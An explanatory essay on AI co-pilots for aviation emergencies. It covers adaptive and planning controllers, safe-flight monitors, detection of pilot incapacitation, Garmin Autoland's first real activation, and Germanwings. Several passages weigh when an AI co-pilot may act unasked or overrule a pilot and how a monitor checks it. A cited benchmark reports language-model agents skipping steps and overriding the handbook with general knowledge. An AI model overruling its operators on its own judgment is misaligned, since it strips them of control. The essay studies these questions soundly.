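Alves and colleagues suggest that an AI co-pilot could have used an adaptive controller, which measures how the aircraft responds to each command and adjusts the next one accordingly. After flight 232's hydraulics failed, such a controller would have had to work out how quickly the aircraft banked when one engine gained thrust, and how long the response took. The idea has some support, because NASA landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, under computer-controlled engine thrust in 1995. But that aircraft was undamaged, and its engineers knew in advance which controls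 would be unavailable. A computer can correct a pitching motion more consistently than a person can, but it can't make jet engines respond faster. It is unknown whether an adaptive controller could have landed flight 232.

### How often do pilots improvise successfully?

To be useful, an AI co-pilot has to do better than the pilots who would otherwise be flying, but it doesn't have to match the crew of United 232. There is surprisingly little evidence on how well pilots do when no procedure fits.

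Pilots often adapt procedures. Sarter and colleagues cite American Airlines data in which weather, traffic control or technical problems required some departure from standard rules on 42% of flights. Few of these departures would have been rescues. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reports that malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of observed normal flights. Neither figure shows how often pilots had to improvise.

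Sarter and colleagues examined 14 accidents that ended better than might have been expected. When a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust just before landing in 2008, the crew partly retracted the flaps to extend the glide, and the aircraft cleared the antennas in front of the runway. When both engines of a TACA Boeing 737 failed in 1988, the pilots flew it partly sideways to lose speed and line up with a levee, a manoeuvre not normally used in airliners.

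These cases show that pilots can improvise well, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose cases with good outcomes and left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis. The cases are also weak evidence for what a single pilot could do, because in half of the 14 accidents, extra pilots who happened to be aboard helped.

A 2003 study that Chandra and colleagues summarise gives a less favourable picture. Of the 107 reports of abnormal events and emergencies it examined, only 25 described situations that the crew had handled well. Pilots generally coped with the emergencies they had trained for, but were often unprepared for the ones that occurred. This sample is probably biased in the other direction, since pilots have more reason to file a report when something has gone badly.

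Neither sample gives a success rate for improvisation, which would require counting all the flights on which no procedure fitted. Without that rate, nobody can say how good an AI co-pilot would have to be to do better than the average crew, let alone a pilot flying alone.

### Rules, imitation and planning

A 1979 study of military pilots, also described by Chandra and colleagues, sorted emergencies by how predictable they are. In a predictable emergency, such as a single failure with clear symptoms, the pilot performs a memorised response. In a partly predictable one, the symptoms are ambiguous or several failures combine, and the pilot has to determine which procedures apply. In an unpredictable one, the pilot has to work out a response from knowledge of the aircraft.

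Alves and colleagues consider three ways to program an AI co-pilot for situations that no procedure covers. The first is to write explicit rules, as engineers do for conventional automation. Such rules suit predictable emergencies and are relatively easy to test. But modern aircraft systems are so interconnected that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of failures, so some combinations will have no rule.

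Engineers could instead train the system on the behaviour of human pilots. It might then handle variations on the cases in its training data, but Alves and colleagues expect it to be brittle in new circumstances, since it would learn only the emergency procedures it had seen. Flights like United 232 are also far too rare to supply many examples. A learned system can also give a confident answer in conditions that are nothing like its training. One remedy is to store a compact summary of the training examples, which could help the software detect when a situation lies outside them, though it wouldn't tell the AI co-pilot what to do.

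Language models have broader training, because they learn from text as well as from recorded examples of a task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergencies in a simulated cockpit and compared their actions with the aircraft's handbook. The agents omitted steps in some runs, and made errors where their general knowledge conflicted with what that aircraft required. Pilots fall back on general knowledge when no procedure fits, but the agents also used it when one did, which is a concern for anyone who hopes such models will improvise.

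The remaining approach is to give the AI co-pilot a model of the aircraft and the flight, and have it search for a sequence of actions that leads to a safe landing. It could find a solution that nobody had written down or demonstrated. The search might take too long, but Alves and colleagues argue that checking any solution it finds is manageable, because the solution's correctness depends on whether the model is valid and complete.

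Damage can make the model wrong, though. After an engine on an Air France A380 broke apart over Greenland in 2017, the flight management system, which is conventional automation, calculated that the aircraft could hold its speed at about 34,600 feet, but it left out the extra drag from the wrecked engine. According to Sarter and colleagues, the captain descended in steps until the speed held at 29,000 feet, then went lower to spare the remaining engines.

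The captain was correcting the calculation by experiment, and an AI co-pilot that plans from a model would have to do the same. His experiment was fairly safe because each step down left him with thousands of feet of altitude to spare. Changing the thrust on one side of an aircraft with no hydraulics is much riskier. Planning seems the most promising approach for unforeseen emergencies, provided the software can detect that its model no longer matches the aircraft and can learn more without losing control.

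### Can a monitor keep the mode safe?

Alves and colleagues would rely on their safe-flight monitor to check the AI co-pilot as well as the pilot. Software that decides when to raise the landing gear may need complex logic, but the monitor needs only one rule, which is that the gear must be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots except in emergencies. If the gear is still down at 8,000 feet, the monitor sounds an alarm, and either the AI co-pilot or the pilot must correct the problem. Only the pilot may override the alarm.

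Engineers can check the monitor more easily than the system it watches, because the monitor never has to choose a manoeuvre. Regulators or an international body could certify one general model, and manufacturers could add the details for each aircraft type.

The landing-gear rule's exception for emergencies would presumably apply in never-give-up mode, so the rule would lapse just as the AI co-pilot began to do things nobody had tested. On Air France 447, the monitor would also have had no reliable airspeed to compare with 250 knots. A monitor for this mode would need some rules that have no exceptions and don't depend on the data most likely to fail. One rule that might qualify, suggested by Alves and colleagues, is that at every moment either the pilot or the AI co-pilot must have accepted responsibility for flying.

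They also want air traffic controllers to treat the mode as if a human pilot had declared an emergency. Controllers could then keep other aircraft away and give the flight priority. The AI co-pilot would abandon the planned route and try to land as soon as possible. Landing early limits how long an untested method has to work. If the method had a 1% chance of failing in any ten minutes, the risk would be 1% on a ten-minute diversion but about 11% over two hours. A fixed goal could also help a pilot absorbed in the fault, since Chandra and colleagues found that pilots have trouble deciding when to stop troubleshooting and plan a diversion.

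Landing "as soon as possible" still requires judgement. The crew of the damaged A380 passed up a closer airport in Greenland because of nearby mountains and flew on to Goose Bay in Canada. An AI co-pilot that always chose the nearest runway would have taken an aircraft with reduced thrust towards high ground.

Alves and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. One is that manufacturers could use the mode to avoid strong certification, because leaving a difficult but foreseeable failure to a mode with lower standards would be cheaper than proving that the aircraft can cope with it. Regulators could prevent much of this by requiring the rest of the system to meet its safety target as though the mode did not exist. They could also require manufacturers to develop a tested response to any emergency that had already happened. Since 1989, for example, nobody has been able to call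 the loss of all hydraulics unforeseeable. These rules would not stop manufacturers from sincerely underestimating a risk, as the DC-10's manufacturer did.

The other objection is that the AI co-pilot might enter the mode when it isn't needed. Real cases are so rare that even a reliable trigger could be wrong most of the times it activates. If one flight in a million needed the mode, and the software entered it by mistake on one in 100,000, there would be ten mistaken entries for every justified one.

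Alves and colleagues think the safe-flight monitor could provide the necessary assurance against this, but that seems optimistic. When the probes iced up on Air France 447, the aircraft was in normal cruise and not breaking any rule of safe flight. The co-pilot would have had reason to enter the mode because the data had become unreliable, which a safe-flight monitor is not designed to detect. Software that compares sensors could detect it, but on Qantas 72 such software let false data through.

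If the AI co-pilot wrongly concludes that it faces an emergency no procedure covers, the harm depends on what it does next. Holding pitch and thrust steady for a minute in cruise would usually do little damage, but steering a healthy airliner by engine thrust alone could destroy it. So it would make sense to require much stronger evidence of an emergency before the AI co-pilot uses its more drastic methods.

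### Offering, obeying and acting unasked

In the Air France example, the AI co-pilot offers to hold the aircraft steady. The pilots keep the authority to refuse, but they may have only seconds to decide. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied a less urgent decision by asking 32 professional pilots to choose airports for diversions. Some versions of their system recommended airports once an emergency had begun, while another gave hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports. With the continuous hints, pilots thought more about factors beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when the system combined hints with recommendations. Pilots have far less time to avoid a stall than to choose an airport, but the result suggests that an AI co-pilot should show its fallback plan before anyone needs it. During cruise, for example, it could display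 the pitch and thrust it would hold if the airspeed readings failed.

Most current assistants for emergencies only supply information. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a language-model adviser for a flight simulator that combines live flight data and weather with passages from the aircraft's manuals, and leaves all decisions to the pilot. Stanford Report (2026) describes a similar assistant that Stanford University and the US Air Force have used in flight. It runs on a tablet, searches manuals and checklists, and returns guidance within seconds.

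According to FlightGlobal, 24 students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 business jet with and without the assistant so that researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. They used a simulator for cascading failures and other situations too dangerous to attempt in flight. The researchers were still analysing the results when FlightGlobal reported on the trial, and they planned to publish them in an academic paper, which does not appear to be out yet.

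Even a good result would mainly show that the assistant helps pilots find and apply written guidance. That would be useful: in a 2005 study that Chandra and colleagues cite, airline pilots sat in front of a cockpit poster while a researcher described the symptoms of a failure, and they had trouble identifying the cause and choosing the right procedure. But finding a procedure faster doesn't help when there isn't one, so the simulator tests may be more relevant than the flights to never-give-up mode.

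A pilot could also ask the AI co-pilot to do something outside its certification. The crew of United 232, for example, might have asked one to manage the engines while they dealt with everything else. Because the pilot has already judged that the situation calls for it, the AI co-pilot is less likely to go outside its certification when it shouldn't, though a confused pilot could still ask for the wrong thing. The AI co-pilot should warn the pilot that the method is unproven and keep showing him how well the method is working, since he may need to choose another.

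Offers and requests are not enough when the pilot is too busy to respond, which is the situation that motivates never-give-up mode. The AI co-pilot must then act unasked. If it was already flying when the trouble began, it can continue without overriding anyone, but if the pilot was flying, it has to take the controls from him and use a method that nobody has certified.

The argument that a machine must not give up justifies an AI co-pilot in continuing to fly, but not in overruling a pilot. On Air France 447, the autopilot was flying when the airspeed probes iced up, so an AI co-pilot in its place could have kept holding pitch and thrust. Once a pilot had taken over and was pulling the nose up, the AI would have had to overrule him without reliable airspeed data of its own.

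## How can a machine tell that a pilot is incapacitated, and how sure must it be?

An AI co-pilot that took the controls from the pilots of Air France 447 would have been overruling the judgement of conscious people on the basis of its own calculations. Taking over from an unconscious pilot is much easier to justify, because there is no judgement to overrule. But the machine must first establish that the pilot is unconscious, usually from indirect signs, most of which a fit pilot can also show.

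### Obvious and subtle incapacitation

Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024) studied, for the European regulator EASA, what would happen if an airline pilot fell ill while flying the cruise alone as the other pilot slept. Their *D-5 Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* places incapacitation on two scales, from total to partial and from obvious to subtle. A massive seizure is total and obvious. Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, is often subtle at first, because the pilot reacts slowly and judges badly but keeps talking and pressing buttons. The hardest cases involve a pilot who is disoriented or obstinate but physically able and still answers colleagues.

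Airline pilots learn to strongly suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague doesn't respond appropriately to two remarks, or to one remark while the aircraft is well off its normal path. The captain at Jacksonville met both conditions.

Even trained people need time to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulator study in which detecting subtle incapacitation took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute, as in the Jacksonville example, would lose 2,250 feet in 90 seconds.

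### How often it happens

Aviation Week's *FAA TRACKING* reports that an FAA study found 39 incapacitations among US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998, in about 85.7 million flight hours, or 0.45 per million hours. Every airliner had at least two pilots aboard, so the rate per pilot was about half that.

Other estimates, all given by Rutten and colleagues, differ enormously:

| Event | Per million flight hours | Basis |
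|---|---|---|
| Total incapacitation of a US airline pilot | 0.45 | 39 cases in 85.7 million hours |
| Sudden, complete incapacitation, age 25–44 | 0.001 to 0.06 | Estimate from population health data |
| Sudden, complete incapacitation, age 55–64 | 0.06 to 1.04 | Estimate from population health data |
| Taking control from a totally incapacitated colleague | 100 | Survey of 6,300 European pilots |
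| Taking control from a subtly incapacitated colleague | 600 | Same survey |

The survey's rate for total incapacitation is more than 200 times the FAA's, partly because the two define incapacitation differently. The FAA looked for medical events, whereas many pilots in the survey described colleagues who had fallen asleep, and fatigue was the cause they mentioned most. A few extreme answers also inflate the survey's averages. One respondent's figures implied taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague every 30 hours, which is hard to believe. The FAA's count is the better guide to strokes and heart attacks.

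The FAA study is a poor guide to subtle incapacitation. It found only 11 cases in which a pilot could still do part of the job, compared with 39 in which the pilot could do nothing. The survey found the reverse, with six subtle cases for every total one. Airlines don't report partial incapacitation systematically, so the FAA probably missed most of it.

In a 1991 survey of airline pilots around the world, stomach and bowel trouble accounted for 58% of cases of incapacitation and blocked ears for another 14%. A pilot with food poisoning can usually say so and hand over the controls. Automatic detection matters for the minority of incapacitated pilots who lose consciousness or don't realise that anything is wrong.

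Medical records don't help much in predicting which pilots will become incapacitated. DeJohn, Mills and colleagues compared airline pilots who had in-flight medical events between 1995 and 2015 with pilots who had none, and found that known heart conditions did not reliably predict incapacitation. A detector therefore has to rely on what happens during the flight.

Second pilots have a good record of keeping flights safe when the other pilot is incapacitated. The ATSB counted 98 incapacitations in Australia between 1975 and March 2006, most of them in airline flying. Ten ended in fatal accidents, all on flights with a single pilot. The International Civil Aviation Organization's recommended method of assessing medical risk assumes that a second pilot reduces the danger by a factor of 1,000. This factor is a planning assumption, but it gives designers a target. To match it, a machine replacing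 the second pilot would have to rescue 999 of every 1,000 such flights.

### What a machine can measure

The simplest detector is a timer. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor restarts its timer whenever a pilot uses certain switches or the radio, and displays a message if too much time passes. Boeing made it inactive below 20,000 feet, during a climb and when the flaps are out, so it is mainly a check for long cruises. But even a fit pilot may have little reason to use those controls during a long cruise. Airbus developed a similar monitor in the early 2000s, and a trial with 28 pilots on 28 flights suggested that control inputs alone could not reliably reveal fatigue. The researchers thought the monitor might need eye measurements too.

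More elaborate monitors would use machine learning to compare a pilot's inputs with what the situation requires. Rutten and colleagues describe these as proposals that nobody has yet implemented. Such monitors might catch a hypoxic pilot who is still pressing buttons, but they would have to distinguish his errors from an unusual response to an unusual problem.

A machine can also prompt the pilot to respond. Railways have long done this with the dead man's switch, which a driver must operate regularly to stop the train from braking. The switch can fail if an unconscious driver keeps a pedal pressed down, as happened in the Waterfall accident in Australia in 2003, or if a drowsy driver responds out of habit. A prompt to read back a changing number would be harder to answer half asleep, but also more of a nuisance.

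Cabin pressure is much easier to measure than consciousness. After a sudden loss of pressure above 35,000 feet, a pilot can act usefully for only about 15 seconds, so a machine that begins a descent immediately may save him before he shows any symptoms. But a pressure sensor measures the danger to the pilot, not his condition, so it gives the same reading whether or not he has put on his oxygen mask.

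Cameras can track closed eyelids, a fixed stare or changes in the pupils. Sunglasses and changing light interfere with them, and a camera mounted in front of the pilot can't see his eyes when he turns his head. Other sensors measure the heart or the brain. Electrodes on the chest give the best heart signal, but they are intrusive, and even talking can disturb the reading. A wristband is more comfortable but less accurate. Electrodes on the head can distinguish concentration from sleep, but electromagnetic fields interfere with their readings.

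Engineers can reduce false alarms from any of these sensors by requiring clearer signs of incapacity, but the warning then comes later. Rutten and colleagues say a pilot might have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before an algorithm could report it reliably. They give no measured false-alarm rates for these sensors in a cockpit, which is a serious gap because those rates largely determine whether an alarm is worth acting on. They recommend combining several kinds of measurement, though European privacy law or pilots' refusal might rule out the medical ones.

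They also propose a safety target. They class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major" because it would significantly reduce safety margins, and regulators allow major failures at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. At the FAA's rate of one total incapacitation per 2.2 million hours, an aircraft with no detector would meet the target. The target is demanding only if subtle cases count. At the survey's rate of 600 per million hours, a detector would have to catch more than 98% of them to miss no more than ten per million hours.

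### How sure is sure enough?

How certain the machine has to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the pilot is incapacitated, given everything the machine has measured. *C*<sub>false</sub> is the cost of taking over from a fit pilot, and *C*<sub>missed</sub> is the cost of leaving an incapacitated one in control, each compared with making the correct choice. If the machine takes over, it makes a mistake only when the pilot is fit, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>false</sub>. If it leaves him in control, the expected cost is *pC*<sub>missed</sub>. Taking over is better when

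*pC*<sub>missed</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>false</sub>

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>missed</sub>)

If a false takeover is as bad as a missed one, the machine should act once incapacity is more likely than not. If a missed takeover is 1,000 times worse, the machine should act at a probability of only 0.1%. An aircraft with nobody flying it will eventually crash, but MCAS showed that a machine acting wrongly can crash an aircraft too. Designers therefore have to make false takeovers much less harmful than missed ones before they can justify such a low threshold.

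A machine can take over on weaker evidence of incapacity if the pilot can easily cancel the takeover. Suppose a missed takeover does 1,000 units of harm and a false one that the pilot can't cancel does 100. The machine should then take over when the probability of incapacity exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9%. Suppose a cancel button reduces the harm of a false takeover to 1 unit for fit pilots who press it promptly, but 1% of fit pilots fail to find it and still suffer the full 100. The average harm of a false takeover falls to about 2 units, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. If half of startled pilots failed to find the button, the threshold would be nearly 5%, and just over half of that reduction would be lost.

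Making a takeover easy to cancel reduces the harm of a mistaken one when the pilot is fit, but it also lets an unfit pilot cancel a takeover that is needed. If a hypoxic pilot presses the cancel button, he stays in control just as if the system had missed his incapacity. A pilot who meant to crash would press it too.

The formula also assumes that the machine must choose at once. Often it can ask the pilot a question first, which is worthwhile if the answer would be informative and the delay would do little harm. At 37,000 feet, with the autopilot on and the cabin pressure normal, waiting another 30 seconds adds almost no risk.

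If a second pilot is asleep on board, the machine can take the even milder step of waking him. A false alarm would only disturb his sleep, so the threshold for waking him can be very low. But he may take several minutes to reach the cockpit, and pilots in the European survey reported that grogginess after waking lasted 17 minutes on average. Meanwhile, Rutten and colleagues say, the aircraft would need to descend after a loss of pressure, avoid other aircraft and deal with an engine fire without human help.

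### Why a very accurate alarm is usually wrong

Incapacitation is so rare that even an excellent detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it happens on one flight in 1,000,000, which is close to the FAA's rate for one pilot over a four-hour flight. Suppose also that the detector catches 99.9% of cases and raises a false alarm on one flight in 10,000. Over a million flights there will be about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so when an alarm sounds, there is only about a 1% chance that the pilot is incapacitated.

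Whether the machine should take over at 1% depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do either way. In the example with the cancel button, the threshold is 0.2%, so the machine should take over. Without the button, the threshold is 9%, so the machine should look for more evidence.

A prompt can supply that evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, works most simply with odds:

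new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if unfit / chance of this evidence if fit)

Suppose a pilot has a 1% chance of being incapacitated, and that fit pilots miss 1% of prompts while incapacitated pilots miss all of them. An unanswered prompt is then 100 times as likely from an incapacitated pilot as from a fit one, so it raises the probability of incapacity from 1% to about 50%. A second unanswered prompt raises it to 99%, if fit pilots miss prompts independently.

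The weak point is the assumption that missed prompts are independent, as it is with duplicate sensors. A fit pilot who missed the first prompt because his headset had failed will probably miss the second for the same reason. If half of the fit pilots who miss one prompt also miss the next, the second silence only doubles the odds of incapacity, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. If a fit pilot who misses the first prompt is certain to miss the second, the second silence adds no evidence. A second prompt is therefore more informative if it reaches the pilot by a different route, such as a vibrating seat after a spoken question.

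An alarm and an unanswered prompt can also share a cause. Severe turbulence makes an aircraft fly erratically, which could set off an alarm, and keeps the pilot too busy to answer the prompt. If fit pilots in those conditions miss 30% of prompts instead of 1%, one unanswered prompt raises the probability of incapacity from 1% to only about 3%. Engineers who measured the miss rate on quiet flights would greatly overestimate the strength of this evidence. They need to measure it during the emergencies and upsets that trigger real alarms.

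A pilot who answers a prompt correctly may still be impaired. If a subtly hypoxic pilot answers 80% of prompts correctly and a fit one answers 99%, a correct answer lowers the odds of hypoxia by only about a fifth. Prompts are therefore much better at detecting unconsciousness than confusion.

### When there is no time to ask

A seizure could make a pilot push the rudder hard over. The rudder is the hinged surface on the fin that swings the nose left or right, and too much rudder can throw the aircraft out of control or break off the fin, as happened on American Airlines flight 587. In such a case, two ten-second prompts would take far too long, particularly near the ground.

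The machine would have to act on the movements of the aircraft and its controls. Full rudder alone is ambiguous, because pilots use a lot of rudder after an engine failure and some when landing in a crosswind. In cruise with every engine running normally, full rudder has few innocent explanations. Suppose a seizure causes it on one flight in 100 million and a fit pilot does it on one in 5 million. Fit pilots would then outnumber those having a seizure by 20 to 1, so the probability of a seizure would be just under 5%. Given the harms assumed above, that is too low to justify a takeover the pilot can't cancel, but easily high enough to justify one he can cancel.

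But a convulsing pilot might hit the cancel button by accident, and his leg might still be braced against the pedal. Software in a fly-by-wire aircraft could ignore the pedal, but in an aircraft with mechanical controls the machine would have to push harder than his leg.

### How Emergency Autoland works

Garmin, an American avionics company, sells Emergency Autoland, the first certified system that lands an aircraft after its pilot is incapacitated. The system is conventional automation.

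According to the trade publication The Air Current, Garmin's automated landing system was inspired by the crash of a Learjet in South Dakota in October 1999, which killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The cabin had lost pressure, and the pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and made its first fully automated landing in early 2016, and the FAA certified the system in 2020.

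The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways Autoland can start. A pilot in distress or a passenger can press a button. If the aircraft flies erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds, then takes over if he doesn't. It also makes this check after an emergency descent, which another Garmin system starts automatically when cabin pressure is too low. Both automatic routes combine evidence of danger with the pilot's failure to respond, much as in the calculation above.

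Once active, the system uses the autopilot and autothrottle to hold the wings level and the speed steady, or to climb if there is high ground nearby. Meanwhile, it chooses an airport by comparing runway dimensions and the latest wind and rain data, which it receives by datalink. It then flies there, announcing its position and "pilot incapacitation" by radio.

The system makes the approach and lands, keeps to the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It can't abandon a landing and try again, so a blocked runway would be a serious problem. According to EASA's *Emergency Autoland*, French air traffic controllers took part in a full test of the system for the first time when the aircraft maker Daher had it certified in Europe. The aircraft landed, stopped and shut down without the pilot's help.

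A pilot can cancel at any time and fly by hand. Garmin worried that frightened passengers might interfere, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to controllers, which keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

Garmin did not have to make Autoland as reliable as an airliner's automatic landing equipment, which has two or three copies of its critical parts. Garmin argued that Autoland would operate only after a catastrophe had already happened. Phil Straub, who heads the company's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its pilot has little chance of ending well. Regulators generally agreed, but neither they nor Garmin has said which requirements were relaxed.

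The argument is sound for an unconscious pilot, because a system that landed safely 99 times in 100 would be far better than having no pilot. But a fit professional crew lands safely far more often than that, so the same system would make the flight more dangerous if it took over from them and they let it continue. The certification therefore depends on the system operating only when the pilot is unable to fly.

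Autoland has spread quickly since 2020. AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) calls it close to standard on owner-flown turbine aircraft. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Yet *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

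### The King Air that announced its pilots' incapacitation

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on their oxygen masks immediately, and Garmin's emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically.

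The aircraft headed for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, a synthetic voice on the tower frequency declared a pilot incapacitated and said the aircraft would land on runway 30. The controller closed the airport to other traffic. The King Air landed at 2:19 pm, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. It stopped safely, and firefighters found two healthy pilots on board.

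Early reports credited the system with saving an incapacitated pilot. The operator then said that the crew had been conscious throughout and had chosen to leave Autoland engaged. In a statement quoted in Casey and Casey's *He Says, She Says*, it cited cloud, mountains, active icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. The operator said the pilots had monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. King Air magazine reports that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day and has operated without incident since.

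Another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else replied that the crew could not change frequency without cancelling the system. The crew therefore had to choose between the automatic landing and full use of the radio, and controllers kept hearing that the pilot was incapacitated.

Joe and Deanna Casey, who both train pilots, disagree about the crew's choice. Joe Casey says that in the thousands of decompression exercises he has run, the pilots who did best took the controls and flew, while those who did worst started by pressing buttons. He doubts the flight needed saving and fears that others will learn to rely on the button. Deanna Casey defends the crew, who had to decide in a noisy and frightening cockpit with information their critics lack. But she probably would not have done the same, and she expects future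 training to tell pilots to switch the system off.

Her position seems more reasonable. Joe Casey's exercises show how pilots handle a decompression when the automation waits for instructions, but this crew's system was already flying the aircraft. To cancel it, they would have had to fly by hand in icing cloud above mountains. Still, they were relying on a system whose safety case was based on no one being able to fly, and the flight manual restricts its use to emergencies caused by incapacitation. The operator cited the pilot in command's emergency authority to depart from the rules. Who would have been responsible for a crash is a legal question.

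A reader's comment on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* claims that the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing the mountains, although there was lower ground to the west. The figures are unverified. If they are right, the route was tolerable for pilots on oxygen but could have harmed the unconscious people the system is meant to rescue.

Joe Casey used to call Autoland "a solution looking for a problem", because nobody had needed it in an estimated 250,000 flight hours, a figure that is his own. We can learn very little from that record, because we would expect less than one incapacitation in that time. The expected number is about 0.06 at the FAA's rate for one airline pilot, and only 0.4 at the highest estimate Rutten and colleagues give for pilots aged 65 to 74. If 2,500 aircraft each fly 150 hours a year, as Casey assumes, the same two rates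 imply a genuine case between every 20 months and every 12 years.

Garmin confirmed that this was the first use of Autoland outside tests and demonstrations. Straub told The Air Current that the company was learning from the event and had designed the system to work even if the crew could do nothing. Garmin had given less thought to what conscious pilots would want, such as control of the radio. The FAA said it was investigating and its findings might lead to new training and procedures. The NTSB was collecting information to decide whether to open an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published any findings.

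The pressure sensor correctly detected the danger, but the announcement of incapacitation was false. According to the FAA's description of the system, Autoland starts after an emergency descent only if the pilots don't respond to a prompt, so this crew presumably didn't respond, either by choice or because they were busy. A fit crew that wants the system to continue has no reason to respond, because responding would only stop it. If 30% of fit crews would let it continue after losing pressure, an unanswered prompt would multiply the odds of incapacity by about three, instead of the 100 in the worked example.

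Garmin could fix much of this by adding a second button that let the crew confirm they were conscious without cancelling the automatic landing. A lack of response would then be better evidence of incapacity. Once the button was pressed, the system could also report to controllers that the pilots were awake and let the pilots use the radio again.

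## Can an aircraft be protected from both a malicious pilot and a faulty machine?

A pilot who intends to crash, unlike the King Air's crew, has a reason to lie about his condition. He can answer every prompt sensibly and cancel any takeover. To stop him, designers would have to remove the pilot override, which also protects the aircraft from a faulty machine.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms and deliberately crashed the plane after the captain left the cockpit.

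Less than half a minute after the door closed, the altitude set on the autopilot changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value an A320 accepts. The autopilot, a form of conventional automation, then flew the aircraft down for ten minutes. The investigators found no fault that could have contributed to the crash. The speed stayed below the permitted maximum, so envelope protection had nothing to correct. The ground-proximity warning system sounded 25 seconds before impact, but it can't move the controls.

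The aircraft's systems therefore held clear evidence of danger almost from the start. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. A controller first asked the crew about their altitude about three minutes into the descent, when the aircraft was at 30,000 feet. Controllers called 11 times on three frequencies and got no answer. The silence was alarming, but it didn't show what the co-pilot intended, because a crew descending after a loss of cabin pressure might also be too busy to answer.

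The outbound flight that morning was more ambiguous. While the co-pilot was alone in the cockpit, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds, and later it was at 100 feet for most of a nearly two-minute period. Controllers expected to see a descent because they had already told the crew to descend.

The captain could not get back into the cockpit because its door was designed to keep out hijackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that resist gunfire and forced entry. Cabin crew can enter an emergency code in case the pilots have collapsed, but a pilot inside can refuse entry, so that a hijacker cannot get in by forcing an attendant to reveal the code. The design gives whoever is in the cockpit final authority over the door, on the assumption that the threat comes from the cabin. The BEA wrote that a door cannot address a risk that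 could come from both sides.

The investigators considered fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot who leaves the cockpit, and a door behind the toilet so that pilots could stay in the secure area, but they recommended none of these. Each would have weakened security or added cost while improving security little or not at all, and they judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat.

### How often pilots crash on purpose

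Deliberate crashes are very rare, but no one knows exactly how rare. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *A future airliner's reduced-crew*, count 17 known homicide-suicides by pilots of large aircraft in aviation history, including flights without passengers. The trade magazine Pro Pilot reports only six since 1970, all in airline operations.

A BEA search of international records found 12 events between 1980 and the Germanwings crash, but not all were confirmed as deliberate crashes. Nobody died in five of them, one of which involved a flight attendant with acute anxiety. The list also includes crashes in which investigators could not rule out a deliberate act but did not establish one. Any count is uncertain, partly because the cause of the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, is still unknown.

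The BEA says the records are incomplete because airlines and crews are reluctant to report such events, and some never lead to an investigation. Court proceedings and medical confidentiality also kept information from its investigators.

Still, a rough rate is useful for judging a defence. If airlines have made about a billion flights since 1970, averaging two hours each, Pro Pilot's six cases equal one in about 170 million flights, or three per billion flight hours. The number of flights is an assumption, and the rate could easily be three times too high or too low.

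Medical rules are poorly suited to the danger of a malicious pilot. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly if his risk of incapacitation is below about 1% a year, because a second pilot can take over. The BEA says a second pilot offers much less protection when the first is acting deliberately, and suggests a limit of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead to such an act. It accepts that this limit may be unattainable. The specialists it consulted said that no one can predict the onset of sudden psychosis and that a patient can hide his history from an examiner.

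### The argument that no design can do both

Alves and colleagues argue that protecting an aircraft from a malicious crew and letting the crew override a failed machine are "mutually exclusive", with no exceptions. They say designers must settle who has final authority before a situation arises. Otherwise, whoever decides what the situation is has final authority.

Two imaginary flights show why. On one, a malicious pilot steers towards a mountain and a sound AI co-pilot tries to turn away. On the other, a sound pilot is on a safe course, but a faulty AI co-pilot has miscalculated the aircraft's position. It tries to turn away from a mountain that isn't there, towards one that is. In both cases the machine's data show a pilot flying at a mountain and refusing to turn, and in both the pilot insists that he is right. A rule that uses only this evidence must give the same answer on both flights:

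| | Malicious pilot, sound machine | Sound pilot, faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine has final authority | Aircraft survives | Aircraft crashes |
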